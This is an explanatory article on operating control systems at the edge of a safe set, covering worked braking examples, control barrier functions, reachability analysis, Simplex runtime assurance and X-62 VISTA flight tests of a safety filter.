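# Can aggressive performance and rigorous safety coexist? Operating at the edge of a safe set without crossing it

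## What do "safe set", "performance" and "the edge" mean?

In control engineering, a safe set is the collection of all conditions from which a system can avoid failure forever. A car driving towards a wall is inside its safe set as long as it can stop in time. The idea matters most where good performance lies close to failure. A racing driver gains time by braking late, and a test pilot may need to fly up to an altitude limit. Engineers who build controllers for cars, aircraft and robots, and researchers who train learning agents, therefore ask whether a system can work at the edge of its safe set without crossing it.

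Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall and cannot steer around it. Its tyres can brake only as hard as friction allows. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.9 and a gravitational acceleration g of 9.81 m/s², the greatest possible deceleration is μg, about 8.8 m/s². A car at speed v then needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, so it can stop within a distance d only if

v ≤ √(2μgd).

With 50 m to the wall, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is √(2 × 0.9 × 9.81 × 50), or about 29.7 m/s (107 km/h). At 30 m/s it needs almost 51 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s with the brakes fully on.

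The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. For the car, the state is just its distance from the wall and its speed. A *policy*, which engineers usually call a controller, is a rule that gives an action for each state. "Hold your speed until it equals the limit for the distance left, then brake fully" is a policy. A *disturbance* is an influence the driver does not choose, such as a gust of wind, a wet patch in front of the wall or an error in the assumed value of μ.

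### The constraint set and the safe set

The *failure set* contains the states that the car must never reach, which here are those in which it has hit the wall. (A car that stops with its bumper just at the wall has not hit it.) All other states make up the *constraint set*. The *safe set* is the largest set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever. A car 10 m from the wall at 30 m/s is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because it needs 51 m to stop. Full braking, the best available action, only slows it to about 27 m/s at impact. At 10 m from the wall, the highest speed in the safe set is 13.3 m/s.

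The edge is therefore the limit of the states from which the driver can still avoid hitting the wall. In a chart of distance against speed, it is a curve that reaches the wall only at speed zero. Let h = 2μgd − v², which is positive inside the safe set and zero on the edge. If the car brakes with deceleration b, h changes at the rate −2v(μg − b). This rate is zero under full braking, when b equals μg, and negative under gentler braking. So a car on the edge that brakes fully travels along the edge until it stops at the wall. If it brakes more gently, it leaves the safe set, although it may not hit the wall until seconds later.

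Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same curve for a vehicle whose maximum acceleration is 1 in either direction. Their second example is an aircraft that must stay at least 30 m from the leader of its formation. A wingman slightly more than 30 m away satisfies this rule but may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time. The state consists of eight numbers, which give the horizontal positions and velocities of both aircraft.

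These examples depend on *invariance*. A set is invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Brakes and engines have limits, so usually no policy can make the whole constraint set invariant. Adding a fixed buffer, such as "stay 10 m from the wall", doesn't solve this, because a car 12 m from the wall and heading toward it at 30 m/s will still break the rule. From every state in the safe set, the driver has at least one action that keeps the car in the set. Mathematicians call this set the viability kernel, and control theorists call it the maximal controlled-invariant set.

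Disturbances shrink the safe set. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which covers controlling the orientation of a rotating body, gives the stricter definition: some admissible control must keep the system within its constraints whatever the disturbance. If friction in front of the wall can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the driver must assume 0.5, and the highest safe speed at 50 m falls from 29.7 to 22.1 m/s. A safe set is thus always relative to a stated range of disturbances. Ice has a coefficient far below 0.5, outside this range, so even the lower speed isn't guaranteed to be safe on it.

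Terms vary between fields, and "safe" itself has two meanings. It can describe any state that is not itself a failure, or only a state from which failure can still be avoided. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every state outside the failure set as safe, so some safe states lead inevitably to failure. In *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call the states that satisfy the constraint the "safe set", and then look for a controller that makes this set invariant. In navigation research, a state that is safe only in the first sense, such as that of the car at 10 m and 30 m/s, is called an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines this as a state from which every path open to the vehicle eventually passes through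 a forbidden state.

### Three measures of performance

Performance is a number that measures how well a system does its task. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, this number is the reward. How much performance a system gives up to stay safe depends on how failures affect the reward.

Suppose the task is to reach the wall as quickly as possible from 100 m away, in a car that starts at 29.7 m/s and cannot go faster. One driver never brakes and crashes after 3.37 seconds. Another holds that speed for 50 m, brakes fully over the last 50 m and stops at the wall after 5.05 seconds. A cautious driver brakes at half strength from the start and stops at the wall after 6.73 seconds.

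| Driver | Crash ignored | Crash counted as 10 s | Only drivers who never crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 3.37 s | 13.37 s | no score |
| Brakes at the last moment | 5.05 s | 5.05 s | 5.05 s |
| Brakes gently from the start | 6.73 s | 6.73 s | 6.73 s |

If the score ignores the crash, requiring safety worsens it by 1.68 seconds, the gap between the driver who never brakes and the one who brakes at the last moment. The best result among all policies can never be worse than the best among the safe ones, and the two are equal only if some policy that is best overall is also safe. But Wang and colleagues note that the controller that is optimal without the safety constraint generally violates it.

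Many benchmarks for learning agents keep reward and failures separate in this way and set a budget for failures. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, gives an agent a budget of 15, 25 or 35 units of safety cost. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered the score by much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. Stricter safety therefore reduced performance, but all the agents compared could still fail occasionally. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to such budgets because a limit on expected cost holds only on average, so a single run can still end in catastrophe. A *hard constraint* holds on every run.

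A second way of scoring counts failure as a finite loss. In the table, a crash adds 10 seconds, and the driver who never brakes comes last. If a crash added only one second, that driver would win with 4.37 seconds. The order changes at a penalty of 1.68 seconds, above which staying safe doesn't worsen a driver's score. Ending a training run at the moment of failure has a similar effect, since the agent loses any reward it could have earned later.

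Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that such a penalty is enough above some finite threshold, provided the system has no randomness and failure follows within a bounded time of leaving the safe set. Above that threshold, the policies with the best penalised reward are also the best among those that never fail, and increasing the penalty further does no harm. The required penalty can be very large, though, if the agent is short-sighted. A car that passes the 50 m mark at 30 m/s and brakes fully hits the wall about 2.9 seconds later. An agent that discounts the future with a time constant of one second gives a loss that far ahead only about 5% of its full weight, so the penalty must be nearly twenty times larger to have the same effect on the decision at 50 m.

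The result of Massiani and colleagues no longer holds when the designer allows a small risk. They show this with a system that has two actions, a safe one that earns nothing and a dangerous one that earns a reward but leads to failure. At the risk level allowed in their example, the best policy takes the dangerous action with a probability of 10%. Only one penalty makes that policy optimal, and at that penalty every other policy scores equally well, including the one that always fails. With a lower penalty, the optimal policy always fails, and with a higher one, it never takes the dangerous action. A designer can therefore use a penalty alone to rule out failure, but not to reliably limit it to a small probability.

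The remaining measure is reward among policies that never fail. Oh and colleagues require the agent to maximise its expected reward while the probability that it ever enters the failure set is exactly zero. For each state in the safe set, they list the safe actions, which are those certain to keep the system in the set. The driver can do nearly anything for the next instant when well inside the set, but at the edge the only safe action is full braking. On this measure, the driver who brakes at the last moment has the best possible time, so safety does not reduce performance. The cautious driver is 1.68 seconds slower because of caution that safety did not require. Engineers call a rule *conservative* if it forbids safe actions, and *permissive* if it intervenes only when it must.

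For these drivers, safety therefore reduces performance if the score ignores crashes, but not if only drivers who never crash are ranked. If the score penalizes crashes without excluding the drivers who have them, the answer depends on the size of the penalty. A figure for how much safety reduces performance means little unless the comparison behind it is also given.

### Safety first, then optimisation

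The last of these measures corresponds to an older engineering procedure. In 2001, control engineers applied this procedure to collision avoidance between two aircraft and to the flight management of a VSTOL aircraft, which can take off vertically or from a short runway. They first computed the safe operating space and expressed it as an explicit formula, then searched within that space for the trajectories that best met a performance criterion.

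Separating the two steps lets engineers compute the safe set once and use it for any number of tasks, as long as the system and the definition of failure stay the same. The car's safe set, for example, depends on the brakes, the road and the wall, not on the driver's goal. Hobbs and colleagues similarly point out that, for certification, a safety mechanism independent of the main controller does not need a new proof each time someone updates that controller.

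The first step, computing the safe set, is the difficult one. For the car the formula takes one line, but according to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method, which computes the set on a grid of states, does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. Even a simplified model of an F-16 fighter can have eight. Engineers instead use smaller sets that they can compute and prove invariant, which makes the result conservative. Wang and colleagues accept a similar loss in the second step because solving the constrained problem directly takes too much computation. A system can therefore perform worse than the best safe policy, even though safety itself does not reduce performance on this measure.

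### The claim and the case against it

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write that autonomous systems need to operate "on the edge of [the] safety envelope but not beyond". They say this because older protection systems are too blunt. When such a system trips, it hands control to a *backup controller*, a trusted policy that returns the machine to a known safe condition, often leaving the task unfinished. They instead propose a *safety filter*, which changes only unsafe commands. For the car, this would be an automatic brake that acts only when the speed reaches the limit for the distance left. Hobbs and colleagues expect such mechanisms to let designers "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". Oh and colleagues go further and call the trade-off "not inherent", based on a theorem about agents that learn under an ideal filter.

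The strongest version of the claim is that a system can operate at the edge for as long as the task requires, stay inside the safe set on every run and under every disturbance in the stated range, and perform as well as the best policy that never fails. A policy that risks failure may still perform better.

In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) agree that the most valuable behaviour lies at the edge of the safe set, but argue that guarantees of invariance are "weakest where they are needed most". A proof of invariance needs a model that is accurate throughout the safe set, and near the edge tyres slide, surfaces degrade and data are scarce. They add that even filters designed to intervene as little as possible steer a system away from the boundary, which directly reduces performance. They propose certifying that the system can recover from aggressive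 driving instead of certifying the driving itself.

The car example shows why model errors are dangerous at the edge. If the true friction coefficient is 0.8 and not 0.9, the highest safe speed 50 m from the wall is 28.0 m/s. A driver who trusts the formula and arrives at 29.7 m/s will hit the wall at 9.9 m/s (36 km/h), even with perfect braking. The driver can allow for such errors by slowing down, but this gives up some of the speed gained by operating at the edge. A tyre's grip is hard to know exactly until the driver has used nearly all of it, so the difficulty remains even with the right measure of performance.

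## When can a system stay at the edge without crossing it?

A system stays inside a set if its motion never points outwards when it reaches the boundary. Mitio Nagumo proved a precise version of this statement in 1942, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Engineers have extended the theorem to systems with controls and disturbances, and many proofs that a controller is safe now use it.

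### Nagumo's theorem

Let h be a function that is positive inside a set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, like 2μgd − v² for the braking car. Let ḣ be the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the theorem in this form:

the set is invariant if and only if ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every state x where h(x) = 0.

A system that moves continuously can leave a safe set only by passing through its boundary, so only the boundary states need to be checked. According to *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, a controller keeps a set invariant if and only if the motion at each boundary state points inwards or along the boundary under every disturbance in the stated range. This is stricter than the condition for a system without disturbances.

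For the car, ḣ = −2v(μg − b) at deceleration b, so only full braking meets the condition on the edge, and it keeps the car on the edge without bringing it back inside. For any largest safe set, even the best action can likewise only keep the system on the edge, except where the edge touches the failure set. If some action could turn the system back inside despite the worst disturbance, it would also keep the system safe from states slightly beyond the edge, so the set would not be the largest.

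This leaves no room for error. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) shows that a system stays in a set despite small added perturbations if its motion on the boundary is directed strictly inwards. But at the edge of the largest safe set, the best action only just keeps the system in. If the car's tyres grip slightly less than the formula assumes, ḣ becomes negative and the car leaves the set.

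One of the theorem's two technical assumptions, as Ames and colleagues state it, is that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. Without it, the test can pass an unsafe system. For example, a system that moves left at speed 1 will leave the set of positions x ≥ 0. With h = x, the test detects this because ḣ = −1 at the boundary. But h = x³ describes the same set and gives ḣ = −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the system wrongly passes.

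The other assumption is that each state has only one possible future, as *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) specifies. For example, a system with velocity √|x| passes the test for the set x ≤ 0, because its velocity is zero at x = 0. It may stay there, but the path x = t²/4 obeys the same equation and leaves the set at once. The condition on the direction of motion in Nagumo's paper guarantees that at least one path stays in the set, at least for a while. To ensure that every path stays, he adds a limit on how sharply the velocity can change just outside the set.

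### Control barrier functions

*Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) notes that a condition that applies only on the boundary is difficult to implement. A controller that followed it literally would do nothing until h reached zero and then brake fully, but a computer that checks the state at intervals would miss that instant.

A control barrier function extends the condition to the whole set. At every state, the controller must choose an action for which

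ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary the rule turns into Nagumo's condition. Ames and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. Under that rule a car could never use up any of its margin, even with hundreds of metres to spare. They also report that the newer condition excludes very little: if some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, and the gradient of h is not zero on its boundary, then h satisfies the condition throughout the set for some choice of α.

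The simplest case is a machine that can set its speed directly, with no need to brake. Let h be its distance d from a wall, so that ḣ = −v, and let α(h) be αh, where α is now a positive number. The condition becomes

v ≤ αd.

A machine that always moves at this limit is at distance d₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, where d₀ is the starting distance. The distance shrinks by the same proportion every second, so the machine gets arbitrarily close to the wall but never touches it. With α = 0.5 per second, a machine 50 m away may travel at 25 m/s and needs 7.8 seconds to come within 1 m. With α = 1 per second, it may start at 50 m/s and needs 3.9 seconds. A larger α allows a faster approach but makes the machine slow down later and harder.

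Distance alone does not work as a barrier function for a car, because the brakes affect distance only by changing the speed. If h is the distance d, the braking force does not appear in ḣ = −v. Ames and colleagues solve this with an *exponential* control barrier function, which in effect applies the condition twice. The car must keep v ≤ αd, and it must also brake hard enough to keep that inequality true. A car travelling exactly at that speed limit must decelerate at α²d. At 50 m, brakes that deliver 8.8 m/s² allow an α of at most 0.42 per second, which limits the speed to 21.0 m/s. The safe set allows 29.7 m/s at that distance, so this barrier function is safe but conservative.

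An engineer who knows the true edge can do better by using h = 2μgd − v². The condition then requires a deceleration of at least

b ≥ μg − αh/(2v).

At 50 m and 25 m/s, the car must brake at 6.25 m/s² if α is 0.5 per second and at 3.67 m/s² if α is 1. If α is 2, it need not brake yet. On the edge, h is zero and the car must brake fully whatever the value of α. So h determines where the edge lies, and α sets how early the controller begins to act. In most models of vehicles and robots, the condition is linear in the control, so a computer can quickly find the permitted command closest to the driver's.

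The condition also applies outside the set, where h is negative and must therefore rise. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because the controller drives the system back if noise or model errors push it out. But this works only if the controls are strong enough to make h rise. Once the car is beyond its true edge, even full braking only holds h constant at a negative value, and the car hits the wall. An engineer who wants the controller to correct small crossings must choose a smaller set, with its boundary some distance inside the true edge.

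### Computing the largest safe set

A control barrier function is useful only if the engineer already has a suitable h. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one from a model of the system, a description of the failure set and bounds on the disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a two-player game in which the controller acts to keep the system out of the failure set and the disturbance acts to push it in.

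In this game the disturbance may depend on the controller's current action, but not on its future ones. The game allows this because a guarantee has to hold even in the wind that is worst for whatever the pilot does, although real wind does not react to the pilot.

Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, with negative values inside it. The value V(x) is the closest approach that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. A computer finds V by working backwards in small time steps. It starts with V₀ = ℓ and repeats

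Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of Vₙ(x′) },

where x′ is the next state. In words, a state is only as safe as the present distance or the best guaranteed future, whichever is worse.

For the car 10 m from the wall at 30 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds and no disturbance, the value starts at 10 m and falls to 7.0, 4.2 and 1.4 m as the calculation covers one, two and three steps. After four steps it is −1.3 m, so even with full braking the car would be 1.3 m past the wall's position, and the computer marks the state as unsafe. The safe set consists of the states whose value stays positive however many steps the calculation covers.

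The number of steps matters in practice because the car needs 3.4 seconds to stop from 29.7 m/s. A calculation that covered only the first second would allow even 54 m/s at 50 m from the wall, because the car would not reach the wall within that second.

A state with a value of exactly zero is not always safe. Bansal and colleagues write that a controller that acts optimally from such a state will "barely" miss the failure set. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard theorems on this point need conditions that researchers often overlook. If touching the obstacle counts as failure and the disturbance can mix its options smoothly, the disturbance can force a failure from a zero-value state, so only states with a positive value are safe.

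Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample in which the disturbance cannot take intermediate values. A vehicle moves forward at constant speed towards a point that it must not touch. Its sideways velocity is the sum of a control between −1 and 1 and a disturbance that is either −1 or 1. If the vehicle starts directly in line with the point, its value is zero, so the standard theorem predicts that the disturbance can force a hit. In fact, the controller can wait until the disturbance has pushed the vehicle slightly to one side and then steer the same way. From then on, the disturbance can cancel the sideways motion but cannot reverse it. They add that practitioners need not worry about such cases, because they affect only states exactly on the edge, where no real machine can stay.

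The memory and computing time required are a more serious obstacle. The standard method stores V on a grid of states. The car has two state variables, so with 100 values for each, its grid has 10,000 points. The two aircraft flying in formation have eight, so their grid has 10¹⁶ points, and storing one four-byte number at each would take 40 million gigabytes. Each additional variable multiplies the memory by 100, and the computing time grows at least as fast. Some models split into smaller parts that a computer can solve separately, though most do not split so neatly. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results of this kind for a drone with ten state variables.

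Neural networks avoid the grid by learning an approximation of V. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to problems with up to 80 state variables. It also describes a safety filter for model racing cars, trained on observations that each contain more than 16,000 numbers, which prevented collisions on a physical car.

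These networks can be wrong about where the edge is. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training penalises errors in both directions equally, so a network may call unsafe states safe as often as it makes the opposite mistake. Its method trains the network to err towards caution. The target solution is never above the true V and at most ετ below it, where ε is a margin the engineer chooses and τ is the time left in the calculation. This solution also remains valid under small model errors, up to a limit set by ε.

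A trained network only approximates that solution. To certify the network, an engineer needs a bound on its error at every state, but testing a finite sample of states can give such a bound only with some probability. Learning the boundary accurately also becomes more demanding as systems become more complex, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026). So for large systems, engineers can find an approximate edge or a smaller set that is provably safe, but rarely the exact edge.

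### Six conditions for a guarantee

Even when the safe set is known exactly, a guarantee at the edge depends on six conditions. The model must be correct, the controls must be strong enough, and disturbances must stay within the stated bounds. The sensors must report the true state, the controller must react fast enough, and the system must start inside the set. The table shows what happens when each condition fails in turn for a car that is 50 m from the wall at its limit of 29.7 m/s and then brakes as hard as it can.

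| Condition | What goes wrong | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The road slopes down by 5%, but the model assumes it is flat | 7.1 m/s |
| Enough control authority | Worn brakes deliver 10% less deceleration | 9.4 m/s |
| Bounded disturbances | A 10 m wet patch has a friction coefficient of 0.5, below the assumed range | 8.9 m/s |
| Accurate sensing | The wall is 1 m closer than the sensor shows | 4.2 m/s |
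| Fast reaction | The brakes respond 0.2 s late | 10.2 m/s |
| Start inside the set | A new obstacle appears 30 m ahead | 18.8 m/s |

Small errors have large effects here because the speed at impact grows with the square root of the error. If the brakes deliver 1% less deceleration than the formula assumes, the car hits the wall at 10% of its original speed, or 3.0 m/s.

An engineer who knows the size of such a shortfall in advance can include it in the calculation. The safe set then shrinks, and the guarantee holds again at the set's new edge. The collisions in the table happen because the calculation left something out.

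**The model.** Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. The model's form matters as well as its parameter values. Barrier function proofs usually assume that the forces on a system change smoothly from state to state, but dry friction can change abruptly. *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) studies systems with such jumps whose safe sets have corners where several constraints meet. It proves that the usual controller, which enforces only the constraint that applies at the current state, is generally unsafe for these systems, and proposes one that also takes the other constraints into account before they apply.

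**Control authority.** Singletary and colleagues say that constructing sets a controller can keep invariant is perhaps the most fundamental challenge in the field. Systematic methods exist for systems with unlimited controls, but real brakes and engines have limits. The rule v ≤ αd is safe for any α if the machine can change its speed at will, but with α = 0.6 it would let a real car travel at 30 m/s when 50 m from the wall, too fast to stop in time. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* handles such limits by adding conditions, each of which removes part of the original set, until the available controls can keep the system in what is left. Another approach keeps only the states from which a trusted backup controller can bring the system to safety.

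**Reaction time.** A car that travels at speed v for 0.2 seconds before its brakes respond covers an extra 0.2v metres. To stop within 50 m, it needs

0.2v + v²/(2μg) ≤ 50.

With μg equal to 8.83 m/s², the highest speed that satisfies this is 28.0 m/s, compared with 29.7 m/s for a car that reacts instantly. The 1.7 m/s loss shrinks only slightly closer to the wall, so it becomes a larger share of the allowed speed. At 10 m the limit falls from 13.3 to 11.6 m/s, and at 1 m from 4.2 to 2.8 m/s.

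A similar limit applies to the machine that sets its speed directly. If it sets its speed to αd every 0.2 seconds and holds that speed between updates, it covers a fraction 0.2α of the remaining distance in each interval. With α = 5 per second it reaches the wall at the end of one interval, and with any larger α it goes past it. A controller with a larger α performs better in theory, but it needs faster hardware to stay safe.

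Bansal and colleagues guarantee safety only for systems that start in the safe set. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (Wang, Dhande and Bansal, 2024) notes that no available control can make a system outside that set safe again. Its controller then limits how far the system violates the constraint, much as a driver who can no longer stop in time still brakes to reduce the impact. The condition can also fail mid-journey. When an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, the highest safe speed falls at once to 23.0 m/s, and a car that was driving at the edge of the old safe set is now far outside the new one. To guarantee safety, the driver must allow for obstacles before they appear.

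**Sensing.** A controller usually acts on an estimate of the state computed from noisy measurements. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated a drone flying towards a goal behind an obstacle of radius 0.5 m, while wind pushed the drone in the worst direction. Without a safety filter, it always collided. With a standard Hamilton–Jacobi filter that treated the estimate as exact, it still collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs. On average, the filter first intervened when the drone was only 0.28 m from the obstacle's surface. The true position may already be outside the safe set when the estimate reaches its edge, and the estimation error keeps changing as the drone manoeuvres.

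The wind and the approximate value function may also have contributed to these collisions. A second simulation better isolates the effect of sensing because it used a car moving at constant speed, a safe set computed on a grid and no wind. The standard filter still collided in 61.3% of runs. Paudel and Borquez then added the estimate's uncertainty to the state so that the filter acts earlier when the estimate is poor. In its more cautious setting, the new filter had no collisions in 2,000 runs with each vehicle, which is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.19%. The drone's closest approach to the obstacle averaged 0.49 m, so it was no longer operating near the physical edge.

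### Noise without a bound

Disturbances shrink the safe set and can eliminate it if their size has no limit. Gaussian noise, the usual model of random error, has no such limit, although it makes very large errors extremely rare.

Suppose a drone hovers 0.5 m from a wall. Ten times a second, turbulence shifts it by a random Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the controller then returns it to its position. The drone hits the wall if a single shift toward it reaches five standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. At ten shifts a second, the chance of a collision is 1% every hour, and on average the drone hits the wall after about four days. At a distance of 1 m, the average wait is far longer than the age of the universe, but the probability of a collision is still not zero.

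At any fixed distance, a small chance of collision, repeated forever, makes a collision certain eventually. Flying further away after every shift doesn't guarantee safety either, because the first shift might already be large enough to cause a collision. So there is no state from which a policy can guarantee avoiding failure forever, and the safe set is empty. If noise acts continuously and pushes across the boundary at full strength, a system that starts exactly on the edge crosses it immediately with probability one.

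The problem lies partly in the Gaussian model, which allows gusts of any size even though real gusts have a physical maximum. An engineer can use a bounded model instead, but a bound that covers every conceivable gust may leave a very small safe set, and a real gust may exceed a tighter bound. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure.

Paudel and Borquez combine the two approaches. In theory, new measurements can correct their estimate by any amount, so a worst-case game cannot handle these corrections directly. They therefore limit the corrections to κ standard deviations and enlarge the obstacle by κ standard deviations of the position error. If the errors are Gaussian and the software estimates its own uncertainty correctly, the probability that the drone is outside the true obstacle at any given moment is at least 98.9% for κ = 3 and 86.5% for κ = 2. In the drone simulations,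 collisions occurred in none of the runs for κ = 3 and in 1.55% for κ = 2. In another simulation, a vehicle had to evade a pursuer despite deliberately large sensor noise. The filter with κ = 3 still allowed collisions in 0.1% to 2.5% of those runs, depending on the initial uncertainty. The probability bound applies to each moment separately, and Paudel and Borquez do not establish one for a whole run, so their guarantee is weaker than a hard constraint.

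## Can an uncertified, aggressive controller be let near the edge?

The guarantees described so far require a controller that provably obeys a safety condition in every state, but many of the best-performing controllers have no such proof. A neural network that learned to drive by trial and error may be faster than any hand-written controller, but nobody can check what it will do in every state. The same is true of a human pilot. Engineers therefore often leave the fast controller unproven and verify a simpler one that can take over from it.

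### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers introduced this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it was running. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues describe its three components in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). A performance controller runs the system in normal conditions and needs no guarantees. A backup controller may be slow, but it provably keeps the system safe starting from any state in a known range. A decision module chooses between the two at every control step. Engineers call the wider family of such mechanisms runtime assurance.

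Jäger and colleagues apply the scheme to a parcel robot that drives at up to 1 m/s along a pavement about 2 m wide and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. A learned controller steers the robot. The backup is a standard method that steers towards a point further along the path. Before the robot sets off, the engineers work out the positions and headings from which the backup keeps it within the 1 m limit. During the drive, the decision module predicts the position and heading that the learned controller's next command would produce one control period later. It allows the command if they are among those worked out beforehand, and otherwise switches to the backup.

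The backup must keep the robot clear of obstacles while returning it to its path. A robot that reliably settles back onto the path can still swing wide enough to hit an obstacle on the way, so the engineers have to remove from the region every state that leads to such a swing.

Switching back also needs care, because two controllers that each keep a system stable can make it unstable if they alternate quickly. Jäger and colleagues therefore require the backup to stay active for a minimum period, the dwell time, before the learned controller may return. In their simulations, the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as it did with standard controllers.

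### Backup sets and blending

Working out the backup's region in advance is practical for a small wheeled robot, but a simplified aircraft model with eight variables is already too large for a grid. The backup-set method, which Singletary and colleagues use, avoids this by testing only the state that the system is in at the moment. At every control step, the computer works through four steps:

1. Simulate the backup controller from the present state over a fixed period T, called the horizon.
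2. Find the closest approach to any limit along the simulated path.
3. Check that the path ends in a condition that the backup is already known to maintain safely, such as standing still.
4. Pass the performance controller's command on, or bring in the backup, depending on the result.

The second and third steps produce a single number,

h_I = min{smallest value of h along the simulated path, h_b at its end},

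where h measures the distance to the limit and h_b is zero or positive in the known safe condition. If h_I is not negative, the backup can complete its manoeuvre without crossing a limit and then stay safe forever. The states that pass this test therefore form an invariant set, and the computer never has to map that set in full. Simulating eight equations for a few seconds is easy for a modern processor.

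For the car approaching a wall, the natural backup is full braking. From 50 m away at 25 m/s, the simulated car stops in 2.8 seconds with 14.6 m to spare, so the driver may carry on. A weaker backup shrinks the set in which the performance controller may operate. With half-strength braking, the highest speed allowed at 50 m falls from 29.7 to 21.0 m/s.

A short horizon also shrinks the set. With T = 2 seconds, the test rejects any speed above 17.7 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall, because the car cannot stop within two seconds. This makes the filter conservative but not dangerous. Hamilton–Jacobi calculations that stop too early instead make the set dangerously large, because they do not require the car to end in a safe condition.

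The simplest way to use h_I is a switch that leaves the performance controller alone until h_I reaches zero and then hands over completely. Singletary and colleagues wanted to spare pilots abrupt changes, so they mix the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I}).

Here, u is the command sent to the aircraft, and β is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the limits, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. On the edge of the set, λ is 1 and only the backup acts.

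The table applies this formula to a driver who travels at 25 m/s and does not brake, taking h_I as the distance in metres that would remain after an emergency stop. It shows how much of the full braking force the filter adds at various distances from the wall.

| Distance to the wall | Distance left after a full stop | Braking with β = 0.1 | Braking with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 64.6 m | 0.2% | 0% |
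| 60 m | 24.6 m | 9% | 0% |
| 50 m | 14.6 m | 23% | 0.1% |
| 40 m | 4.6 m | 63% | 10% |
| 36 m | 0.6 m | 94% | 74% |

With the smaller β, the filter starts braking early and increases the braking gradually. The larger β leaves the driver in control for longer, but the braking then rises steeply over a few metres.

Earlier filters built on backup sets searched for the safe command closest to the pilot's. That search needs the gradient of h_I, which describes how the whole simulated manoeuvre would change if the present state were slightly different, and calculating it takes a lot of computation for models with many variables. Blending needs only the value of h_I, but the blended command is usually not the safe command closest to the pilot's.

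### Flight tests on the X-62 VISTA

Singletary and colleagues tested this filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter that Lockheed Martin modified for research on autonomous flight. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, they completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. They published the results in March 2026 and, as far as they know, no one had used control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

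The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. An aircraft in a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ follows a circle of radius V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so a jet flying straight at a boundary must begin its turn at least that far away. A jet flying parallel to the boundary can be much closer. As with the car, the minimum distance depends on speed and direction.

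In the altitude test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (5,700 and 6,900 m). The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor. In the geofence tests, the pilot flew straight at an invisible vertical boundary. The filter banked the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary, then overrode the pilot's attempts to roll towards it for about 25 seconds. Other tests combined the boundary with an altitude floor and a 4 g limit on the load factor, the force that presses the pilot into the seat. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

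The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence, but Singletary and colleagues measured the load factor exceeding its limit several times by fractions of a g. They still report a success rate of 100% and write that the filter ensured the prescribed constraints in all tests.

These overshoots came from a shortcut in the design. The filter capped the commanded load factor rather than the aircraft's actual load factor. The proof was correct for the model, in which the aircraft approaches a commanded value gradually and never exceeds it. The real actuators behave in a more complicated way, and the aircraft overshot the command and exceeded the limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a more detailed actuator model or a lower cap, though a lower cap would keep the aircraft out of part of the permitted range.

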